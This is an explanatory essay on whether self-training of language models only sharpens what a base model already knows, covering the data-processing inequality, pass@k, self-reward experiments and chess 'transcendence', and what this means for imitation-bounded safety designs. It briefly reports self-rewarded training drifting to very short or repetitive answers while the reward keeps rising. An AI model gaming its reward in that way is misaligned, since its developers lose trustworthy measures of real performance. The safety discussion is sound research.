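# What the sharpening account of self-training implies for human-level ceilings on imitation-trained AI

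## Self-training, support and what a human-level ceiling could mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, most of which people wrote, and then train it further for particular purposes. One common kind of further training is self-training, in which developers sample many answers from the model, select some of them, and train the model on the selected answers.

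Researchers disagree about what self-training can add. According to the sharpening account, which Huang, Block and colleagues formalised in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), a model that learns only from scoring its own answers gains no new knowledge. Training just shifts probability onto answers that the model could already give. Some proposals for safer AI rest on the inference that such a model can never exceed human ability, because those answers derive from human writing. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what "could already give" and "human ability" mean, and both phrases have several readings that are easy to confuse.

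### How a base model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 or 100,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random as it increases. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

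Pretraining trains a model to predict real text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, this moves the model's distribution towards that of the text. The penalty does not reward truth, so if most writers get some fact wrong in a given context, the model with the lowest penalty gets it wrong equally often. A model at the end of this stage, before any self-training, is called a base model.

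The Allen Institute for AI, for example, pretrained its openly documented model Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), about 76% of these came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code, with small amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia text. A further stage of 100 billion tokens combined the best of this material with mathematics and coding problems, factual questions and examples of following instructions. So even a base model has usually had some practice at tasks.

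The description "mostly human text" is also becoming less accurate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Olmo 3's web data ends in late 2024, before the steepest part of that rise. Developers filter web text heavily, so the share that reaches a training set may be quite different. Still, a base model built now probably learns from some output of older models that had gone through self-training, so the premise that everything in it derives from people is only approximately true.

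### One round of self-training

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, described a plain version of the loop. They ran it on Google's PaLM 2 models, with 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes many answers to each problem, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. An automatic check scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
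3. The developers train the base model to predict the answers that scored 1, using the same kind of penalty as in pretraining.
4. The newly trained model supplies the samples for the next round.

Step 3 starts from the original base model every time, which limits how far the result drifts. Gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and Singh and colleagues thought overfitting to a small set of problems might be the cause.

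In its ideal form, step 3 targets the distribution $q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p$ is the current model's probability of giving answer $y$ to problem $x$ and $r$ is the score. With scores of 0 and 1, this is the model's own distribution with the failed answers removed and the rest scaled up. If 2 of 100 sampled answers are right, the next training set includes only those 2 for that problem, and it can't include a better answer that was never sampled.

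Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works on the same principle but makes many small updates, drawing fresh samples from the model as it changes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a popular variant in which the model writes a group of answers to one problem. Each answer's credit is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When every answer fails, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

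The disagreement about ceilings is largely about step 2. Developers can filter for correct final answers, for the answer that most samples agree on, or for answers that the model itself judges to be good; all three appear in a survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Majority agreement and the model's own judgement are self-rewards, since they need nothing but the model. The simplest self-reward in the work of Huang and colleagues is the log-probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. For each prompt they draw $N$ answers, keep the most probable one, and train on what they kept. This is sharpening in its pure form. No outside signal enters, and as they point out, a theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that the procedure cannot create information that was not already in the model. They attribute the gains to computation. It is cheap to calculate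 how probable a given answer is but can be very hard to find the most probable one, so training can bring within easy reach something that was only implicit before. (They also prove limits on the method, which turn on how much probability the base model gives to good answers.)

A verifier is a check whose result does not come from the model, such as a proof checker, a test suite or the outcome of a game. The result can carry information that the model lacked, but the verifier can still depend on people. In the common RLVR set-up, as Yang and colleagues observe, the verifier checks the model's output against a reference answer or a test suite that came with the task. Outside information can also enter during sampling. In STaR, an earlier method that Singh and colleagues compare with their own, developers show the model the right answer to a difficult problem and have it write a solution that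 reaches that answer. When Singh and colleagues tried this, they got many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

### Four things called support

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. A natural way to state the sharpening account is that self-training never leaves the support of the base model. Whether this is true depends on which of at least four sets "support" refers to. The statement is false for some, trivial for another, and an open empirical question for the last.

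**The strings in the training data.** This is the narrowest reading, and base models constantly generate strings that are not in the data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the entire training set of Pythia-12B, an open model, for text the model had generated. About 93% of its ten-token sequences and 99% of its hundred-token sequences did not occur there. For human text written after the training data was collected, the figures were 98% and 100%. The model therefore copies more than people do, and much of what it copies is software licences and boilerplate code.

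Exact matching overstates how novel a model's text is, because it counts a paraphrase as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared texts by meaning instead, using two families of small open models. They found that the models drew on their training data over much longer stretches than exact matching had indicated. Yet when one family, SmolLM, continued a human-written passage, its text was about as close to the training data as new human text was. This evidence shows that a model isn't limited to repeating strings from its training data, but it doesn't show that the new sentences are any better than the old ones.

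**What some person might plausibly write.** This is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that a model stays within human behaviour. It is also the hardest of the four to specify, because nobody can list every sentence a person might have written. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) define a similar set, the tokens a writer would accept at a given point in a text, but say that they never measure it. They observe only the tokens writers chose. The typical choice ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally pick a word far down the list.

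Common sampling settings cut off the bottom of that list. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. Across five open models, such settings ruled out between 8% and 18% of the tokens that people had used, so in this respect a model in ordinary use is narrower than human writing.

The model's **nominal support** is its support in the strict mathematical sense, the set of all strings with positive probability. In the softmax formula above, $e^{z_i/\gamma}$ is positive for any finite score, so every token has a positive probability at every step. A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. The nominal support therefore includes every string that the vocabulary and length limit permit, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues note in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), unless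 a sampling rule or the rounding of very small numbers sets the string's probability to zero.

The training penalty also pushes models away from assigning zero probability to any word. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain that this penalty, $-\log p$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a model that gave a word zero probability would incur an infinite penalty if the word appeared. They treat a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a small, nearly uniform component that covers the whole vocabulary. The model's support is therefore larger than the true distribution's, and cutting off unlikely tokens is an attempt to recover the true support.

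It follows that training never takes a model outside its nominal support, but this is almost uninformative because that support includes both a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture and a page of random characters. An untrained network with random weights has the same nominal support as the best model in the world with the same vocabulary and length limit. The claim would also hold if the developers trained the model on physics papers from another civilisation, so it is not specific to self-training.

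A model's practical reach is the set of questions it answers correctly at least once in a stated number of attempts, since what matters in use is whether a right answer ever turns up. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-s)^k$. When $s$ is one in a thousand, a single attempt nearly always fails, but a thousand attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

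This can be far from nominal support. Suppose for simplicity that a proof is 1,000 tokens long and only one wording is correct. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, and no feasible amount of sampling would produce it. At 0.99 per token, the proof appears about once in 23,000 attempts, and at 0.995, about once in 150. Small gains in per-token probability can therefore bring an answer within practical reach of sampling without changing the nominal support.

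Practical reach has its own weaknesses as a definition. It depends on the number of attempts and the sampling settings, and failure to find an answer never proves that the answer is out of reach. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 attempts without a success establish, with 95% confidence, only that the chance per attempt is below about 1 in 2,700. Many tests also check only the final answer, so a question can fall within a model's practical reach at a very large $k$ even if the model has no method for solving it. For example, if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing will find it within 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

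### Three ceilings

"Human-level" is as imprecise as "support". In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) warn that human performance may become a bottleneck when developers train a scoring model on human preferences. They do not specify whether this means the performance of the raters, the best rater, or the best expert anywhere.

At least three different limits could be at stake.

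- *The best individual on one task.* The model never outperforms the strongest living chess player at chess, or the best radiologist at reading scans. A single task on which it does better is enough to refute this.
- *The best individual across all tasks.* The model never has a wider range of ability than some one person has. This is much easier to break. A model that merely equalled a good specialist in tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, and in a few hundred other subjects, would exceed every person who has ever lived in breadth, without being the best at anything.
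- *Humanity as a whole.* The model never produces anything beyond what people have collectively produced, or could produce.

The limit for humanity as a whole could mean either what people have produced so far or what they could produce given enough time. A machine would exceed the first limit by proving one new theorem. It is hard to see what would count against the second, because a person could in principle have written down any proof that a machine finds. Like the claim about nominal support, this version is hard to refute mainly because it excludes so little. To be informative, it needs a limit on time, effort or number of people, such as what the best thousand researchers could do in ten years.

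These distinctions matter most to people who propose imitation-bounded designs, which are AI systems that are supposed to be safe because they do only what the people they imitate could or would do. If a system cannot outperform the best individual on any task, its overseers can hope to find someone able to follow its work, and it should not come up with a manipulation or a weapon that is beyond every human expert. A ceiling at the level of humanity as a whole is far less reassuring, because humanity as a whole has built nuclear weapons. Developers will also want to improve an imitator, and self-training is an obvious way to do it. The safety argument might survive that improvement if self-training only sharpens, but it needs some other support if self-training can carry the system past the people it imitates.

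### Two invented questions

Suppose many people have answered two questions in writing, and a base model has learned to give each answer as often as they did. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answers | six different ones, 0.1 each | a common misconception, 0.6; three others, 0.1 each |

On question A, most people are wrong, but they are wrong in different ways. On question B, most people make the same mistake.

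## The case for a ceiling

A developer who has a base model but no answer key for questions A and B can still train the model on its own answers. The case for a ceiling begins with a theorem about the limits of this training, but its main support is an account of what the training does.

### No new information

The data-processing inequality is a standard result in information theory. Let $W$ be some unknown fact about the world, $X$ the data that people have collected about it, and $Y$ anything that a computer produces from $X$, with or without the help of random numbers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write the result as

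$$I(Y;W) \leq I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose someone tosses a coin out of our sight, and a witness who is right 90% of the time writes down the result. The note carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. We can copy the note, paraphrase it or train a neural network on it, but nothing made from the note alone will carry more information about the toss than the note does, and no guess based only on it will be right more than 90% of the time.

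Self-training without an outside check is a longer chain of the same kind, running from the facts to human text, the base model, the answers sampled from it, and the retrained model. Each stage depends on the facts only through the stage before it, so no stage can contain more information about the facts than the one before it. Repeating the loop doesn't change this, and neither does a better way of scoring the answers, as long as the scores also come from the model.

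This bound is much looser than it looks. It covers all human text combined, which contains far more than any one person knows. It also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. The axioms of arithmetic already determine which theorems follow from them, so a machine that proved a famous conjecture from those axioms would gain zero bits in this sense. Finzi and colleagues think the inequality misleads people about AI training because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

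Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata. Each one is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. For one rule, the models learned everything learnable almost at once. For another, they made no progress, because the output was indistinguishable from noise at that level of computing power. For a third, they kept improving throughout training. All three rules are equally short to write down, so what the models could learn came from running the rule rather than from its description. Computation alone can therefore produce data that a limited learner benefits from, although Finzi and colleagues warn that learnable structure, as they measure it, isn't guaranteed to be useful for any particular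 task.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts the inequality but similarly points out that all procedures working from the same inputs have the same information ceiling, so the ceiling can't be used to predict which of them will discover something. The theorem alone therefore doesn't set a limit near human ability. A tighter limit has to come from the particular computation that sharpening performs.

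### Searching for the likeliest answer

Huang and colleagues attribute the gains from self-training to computation rather than new information. They adopt the idea of "hidden knowledge", which is knowledge that a model's probabilities contain but that is difficult to extract.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, can miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins an answer with "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. After "yes" it splits its probability evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. After "no" there is only one continuation, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.4, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it starts with "yes". With thousands of tokens, there are too many possible answers to check them all. Huang and colleagues note that finding the most likely one is NP-hard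 in the worst case, so no fast method is likely to work every time, even though the probability of any given answer is easy to compute.

Their framework turns this difference into a training objective. They write $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, so their log-probability self-reward is

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

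A model counts as sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives the base model's most likely answer with probability at least $1-\delta$. This definition does not require the answer to be correct. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the most likely answer is useful.

Getting $\delta$ below one half is enough for greedy decoding to find the whole answer. A complete answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so it can't be larger than any one of them. If the answer has a probability above 0.5, every token must too, which makes each token the most likely at its step and the one greedy decoding picks.

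Huang and colleagues analyse two sharpening algorithms. One, described earlier, fine-tunes the model on the most likely of $N$ answers. With ten draws on question A, it selects the right answer if that answer appears at least once, which happens about 99.4% of the time. On question B, it selects the misconception about 99.99% of the time with the same number of draws.

The other algorithm uses reinforcement learning. It looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

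$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average self-reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution departs from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. For any reward $r$, the best solution to a problem of this form is the base distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here the reward is itself the logarithm of the base probability, so $e^{r/\beta}$ is just $\pi_{\text{base}}^{1/\beta}$, and the solution is

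$$\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales. A smaller $\beta$ gives a higher power, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability ends up on the most likely answer. When the model chooses among a fixed list of options, this is equivalent to lowering the softmax temperature. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the second most likely answer stays second and falls further behind the first.

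### Questions A and B after sharpening

On question A, squaring gives 0.16 for the right answer and 0.01 for each of the six wrong ones, a total of 0.22, so the right answer's probability rises to 0.16/0.22, or about 0.73. On question B, squaring gives 0.01 for the right answer, 0.36 for the misconception and 0.01 for each of the other three, a total of 0.40, so the right answer's probability falls to 0.025. Squaring a second time, with the result of the first round as the new base, has the same effect as a single round with $\beta = 1/3$.

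| | Base model | Squared once | Squared twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| A: six wrong answers together | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| B: right answer | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0008 |
| B: common misconception | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.997 |

If a test consists half of questions like A and half of questions like B, the base model scores 25%. After two rounds it scores about 49%, and however long training continues it will never pass 50%. This is the ceiling in its most exact form: **a fully sharpened model is right on the questions where the base model's favourite answer was right, and on no others.**

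Sharpening also causes a loss that the average score doesn't show. The base model has a 99.5% chance of answering question B correctly at least once in 50 attempts. After two rounds of squaring, that chance is about 4%. Sharpening has nearly doubled the score on a single attempt, but the model is now very unlikely to solve half the questions even in 50 attempts.

The calculation treats each answer as a single string, which overstates how well the method works. Suppose people word the right answer to question A in eight equally common ways, each with a probability of 0.05, while each wrong answer has only one wording. Every wrong answer is then more likely than any one version of the right answer, and squaring lowers the right answer's total from 0.4 to 0.25. Differences in length also distort the result. A 100-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about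 0.00003, whereas a 10-token answer at 0.5 per token has about 0.001. The self-reward is therefore higher for the short answer, despite its much lower probability per token.

Scoring by majority agreement avoids the problem with wordings, because it adds together all the responses that end in the same answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyze this reward under the same kind of KL penalty in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Training to the optimum in each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ every time. Real training takes only a small step in that direction, but they prove that it still converges on the initial majority answer, assuming that the majority never changes and that each step increases its share. They argue that other rewards drawn from the model alone, such as rewards for low uncertainty, also sharpen the initial distribution.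 So the limit doesn't depend on using log-probability as the reward. Majority agreement would favor the right answer to question A, which is split among eight wordings, but it wouldn't help with question B.

### The cost of reaching the target

How much sampling does sharpening need? Huang and colleagues tie the cost to a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{\star}(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

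Here $y^{\star}(x)$ is the base model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of one in a hundred, it takes about a hundred draws to see it, and the coefficient is the average of this number over prompts. A few prompts can dominate the average. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.5 for 99 prompts and one in a million for one other prompt, the coefficient is about 10,000.

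The value is 1/0.4, or 2.5, for question A and 1/0.6, or about 1.7, for question B, so question B is easier to sharpen by this measure. Good coverage makes the favourite answer easy to find, whether or not that answer is any good.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that only samples answers from the base model and looks up their probabilities needs a total number of samples $m$ of at least roughly

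$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log |\Pi|}{\epsilon^{2}\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

where $C$ is a bound on the coverage coefficient and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. Leaving the logarithms aside, ten times worse coverage means ten times as many samples, and halving the share of prompts on which the method may fail means four times as many. Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ comes close to this minimum. (A variant that draws more answers to the harder prompts does better, with a cost that grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.) The basic reinforcement learning method needs only two answers per prompt but many more prompts, and it also requires the likeliest answer to be ahead of the runner-up by some minimum margin.

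Exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage. An exploring algorithm earns a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers, so it doesn't rely on the base model producing the right string by chance. If the model has a simple internal structure, what the algorithm learns from one answer also carries over to others. Huang and colleagues show that, for a simplified class of models with $d$ parameters, the coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with $d$ while the amount of exploration needed grows only polynomially.

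Exploration can find answers that the base model would almost never have given, but the target is still the answer to which the base model gives the highest probability. Exploration makes that answer easier to find without changing it, so it doesn't offer a way through the ceiling. On question B, it would lead to the misconception, just as sampling does.

### Gains and losses in experiments

Whether sharpening helps in practice depends on how often a model's most likely answers are right. Huang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open ones, on six tasks covering mathematics, logic and college science. They drew 50 answers to each question, kept the most likely one, and compared the results with greedy decoding. Across all 42 results in the conference version of their paper, accuracy rose in 24 cases and fell in 18, with a median relative gain of about 1.6%.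 Mistral-7B improved by between 10% and 29% on five of the six tasks, while GPT-3.5 got worse on four.

The measured gain from sharpening depends heavily on the baseline. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers improved accuracy in every case compared with ordinary random sampling. But greedy decoding is already a rough form of sharpening, so it provided much of the benefit with a single answer. Where accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, Huang and colleagues blamed weak models whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and a preference for short answers, which cut out useful reasoning.

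They then trained two models on the selected answers, using four combinations of model and task that had looked promising. All four improved on greedy decoding, by 2% to 19% in relative terms. These figures are for the best checkpoint saved during training. If they chose that checkpoint by its accuracy, the choice added a little outside information.

For most questions, at least one of the 50 answers was correct. Some of this is luck, since 50 guesses at a multiple-choice question will nearly always include the right letter. On the mathematics tasks, though, it probably means the models often produced a right answer that the self-reward failed to select.

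Models can also judge their own work in words. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked base models to grade their own answers, and measured what they call the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_{\text{filtered}}) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$'s answers, and $J(f_{\text{filtered}})$ is the accuracy of the answers left after the model discards those it grades poorly. If the gap between the two is zero, the model's grades don't help separate right answers from wrong ones, and training on the filtered set won't improve accuracy.

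They sampled 128 answers per question from models of several families. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any grading method, even though they got some of the problems right. Larger models had one. With the more reliable methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. Better base models can therefore gain more from grading themselves, which matters for any argument about ceilings.

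The gap also varied with the kind of task. On 3,610 factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, but the gap was less than one percentage point for it and for the smaller Qwen-2 models. A model that has never learned a date can't recognise the right one when it sees it. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, and on 288 small puzzles, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, because an easy check only helps a model that can carry it out.

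Song and colleagues also repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models of four sizes. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. Some of the apparent progress in the first round came from the two smaller models learning the required answer format. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts and less likely to solve it in many, as one would expect from questions A and B.

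He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened whatever answer the model had started with. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the two cases that improved, greedy decoding initially gave a wrong answer, but the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. This is roughly what Huang et al. mean by hidden knowledge.

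With a larger training set of about 17,000 problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer at first worked as well as training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the self-reward kept rising. He et al. tried five kinds of self-reward and many settings, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable run lasted only about 1,000 training steps. Some of the failures had little to do with popular misconceptions. Rewarding raw probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition.

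Self-training does not clearly work better when the model also writes the questions. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one such method, R-Zero, for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and was declining by round 9. To measure how much was new in each round, they fitted a small language model to the previous round's text and checked how much worse it predicted the new text. The difference reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. Because this test measures the text's novelty and not its truth, it can't show that the model had run out of facts to draw on, but the result is consistent with a loop that has a limited supply of useful material.

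These experiments used fairly small models, mostly on mathematics. They are good evidence that performance levels off or declines under self-training without outside help, but not that this happens at human level. The 72-billion-parameter model that solved 26% of small Sudoku puzzles after filtering was well short of a competent person, and a stronger base model could level off at a different point.

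### The ceiling argument in premises

Getting from these results to a human-level ceiling takes several more steps. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. What a base model has learned about the world comes from text that people wrote.
2. Computation on the model's own outputs adds no information about the world.
3. *(Unstated)* The signal that selects answers comes only from the model.
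4. *(Unstated)* Training on the selected answers merely reweights answers that the base model could already give.
5. *(Unstated)* Answers derived from people are no better than people.
6. Therefore, self-training cannot lift the model above human ability.

The first premise is approximately true, apart from the growing share of AI-generated text on the web. The second is the data-processing inequality, which applies only where the third premise also holds, so it doesn't apply when training uses a proof checker or game results. The third premise is true of sharpening by definition, but much of what developers call self-training doesn't satisfy it.

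The fourth premise is trivial if "could" refers to nominal support, so for the argument to work, "could" must refer to practical reach. Even for pure sharpening, the premise simplifies what happens in a real network. The formula with the exponent $1 + 1/\beta$ treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. He and colleagues trained their model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems, which it had never trained on, went from wrong to right.

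The shared weights can also do damage. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that a theory that treats each problem separately can't explain why training sometimes pulls all problems towards one common answer, or why this depends on the number of problems. Neither effect shows that a model can surpass its sources, but they do mean that nobody can predict a trained model's answers by raising the base model's probabilities to a power.

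The fifth premise is the step from "nothing new" to "nothing better than human". Its plausibility depends on the kind of question, and the case for it is strongest on very hard problems. To outperform the leading experts, a model has to be right where nearly all of them are wrong or have no answer. If it has learned to answer such questions the way people do, its most likely answer will usually be wrong, and sharpening will make the model wrong more often, as on question B. On this view, self-training helps most on questions where the correct answer is already the most common one people give, and does the most harm on those where a superhuman answer would be worth having.

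This argument is serious, but it assumes that the model treats a hard problem as a single question with a popular answer. A long proof consists of many small steps, each of which may resemble question A even if no person has put them together. Sharpening could then make every step reliable and the whole proof likely. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token proof, raising the probability of each token from 0.99 to 0.995 made the proof about 150 times as likely. Whether hard problems generally break up like this is an empirical question, and the data-processing inequality has no bearing on it.

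### Who draws the conclusion

Researchers who study self-training usually claim less than the full argument does. He and colleagues write that methods which reward a model using its own probabilities can't take it beyond what it already knows, and they recommend outside checks. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which describes a method where a model writes its own practice problems, lists two limitations: the method can only amplify existing knowledge, and errors the model makes consistently still get into the training data. Both works describe limits relative to the base model, and neither equates those limits with human ability.

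*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) states a ceiling more clearly. Its method trains a model to tell human-written responses from those of its own previous version, and the process stops when the two distributions match. The paper concludes that a fixed set of human data "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance, and suggests a changing target as a route to superhuman results. The ceiling follows directly from the objective, which is to reproduce the human distribution. The same reasoning doesn't apply to sharpening, because sharpening moves a model toward the most likely answer in that distribution, which can be much better or much worse than a typical one.

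The conclusion is more common in informal discussion. The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* describes a conversation in which someone suggested that language models can't exceed human intelligence because they learn from human writing. The post rejects the idea, and the other person apparently gave it up within minutes. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* makes a milder argument, that language models are under weaker pressure to surpass human ability than systems trained by open-ended reinforcement learning. This is a claim about what training encourages, and it could be true even if no ceiling exists.

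Huang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They introduce self-improvement as a possible way to do better than the distribution of human-written data directly allows, and question A is a case where it would. Only 40% of the people who answered it were right, while the model is right 98% of the time after two rounds. Whether the model has also overtaken the best of those people depends on whether the same 40% are right about everything or different people are right about different things, which can't be determined from the probabilities for a single question.

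## The case that pooled human data already holds better-than-human answers

Suppose 1,000 people take a test of 100 questions. On every question, 400 choose the right answer and the other 600 divide evenly among six wrong ones, as on question A. If the same 400 people are right every time, each of them scores 100 and nobody can do better. If a different 400 are right each time, more or less at random, the average person scores 40 and the best probably scores about 56, but the most popular answer is still right on all 100 questions.

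A model that has learned to answer as this crowd does will score 100 once training has fully sharpened it, because it then always gives the most popular answer. This requires no information beyond what the crowd wrote down. The example contradicts only the fifth premise of the ceiling argument, that answers derived from people are no better than people.

### Why imitation alone isn't enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this effect its name and a precise definition. They consider $k$ experts. Faced with an input $x$, such as a chess position, expert $i$ gives output $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. One expert, picked uniformly at random, responds to each input in the training data. A model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent then learns the experts' average:

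$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Let $R(f)$ be the average score of $f$ over a set of test inputs, and let $\hat{f}$ be the model. Transcendence means that

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

So the model has to beat the best expert's average over the whole test. It doesn't have to beat every expert on every question.

A perfect imitator never manages this. If we sample from it at temperature 1, which reproduces the learned distribution exactly, its average score is

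$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \leq \max_i R(f_i)$$

The imitator's score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's score. On the test above, an exact copy of the crowd would score 40.

Lowering the temperature toward zero moves all the probability to the most likely output, which is the one with the most support among the experts. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe low-temperature sampling as an implicit majority vote, though a plurality is enough. On the test above, 40% suffices because the opposition is divided. They prove that every sufficiently low temperature produces transcendence if and only if the model's most likely outputs score better on average than the best expert. Sharpening by training has much the same effect, but makes the change permanent. In this setting, the model's advantage over its best source comes entirely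 from sharpening.

In the first of two cases in their analysis, a single expert knows the right answer but responds at random some fraction of the time. Sampling at low temperature removes the random responses, so the model outperforms the expert it learned from. This meets the definition of transcendence, but only in the sense that a person who is paying attention outperforms their own average.

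In the other case, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses elsewhere. Suppose there are 20 such specialists, a test spread evenly over their areas, and 30 possible answers to each question. Each specialist is right about 8% of the time. So is a model that imitates them exactly, because 19 of the 20 are guessing on any given question. But the guesses are spread over all 30 answers, so each wrong answer gets about 3% of the probability and the right one gets about 8%. At low temperature the model picks the most probable answer, so it is always right.

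Sharpening can find the right answer even when no expert gives it most often. Suppose one person gives the right answer 40% of the time and guesses too high 60% of the time, while another is right just as often and otherwise guesses too low. Sharpening either person's answers alone would make that person always wrong. Their average gives 40% to the right answer and 30% to each wrong one, so sharpening the average gets it right. This is a stronger kind of transcendence, since the model beats each expert even if that expert always gives their most frequent answer.

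### Weak chess players, pooled

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, using about a billion games that people played on Lichess in 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each model trained only on games between players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

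To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three difficulty levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

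A gain of up to 500 points is large, but 1500 is a modest level of play. Lichess gives newcomers that rating, and its strongest players are rated more than a thousand points higher. The experiment shows that a model can beat everyone it learned from. It doesn't show a model beating the best human players, and nobody has shown that pooling those players' games would produce a similar jump.

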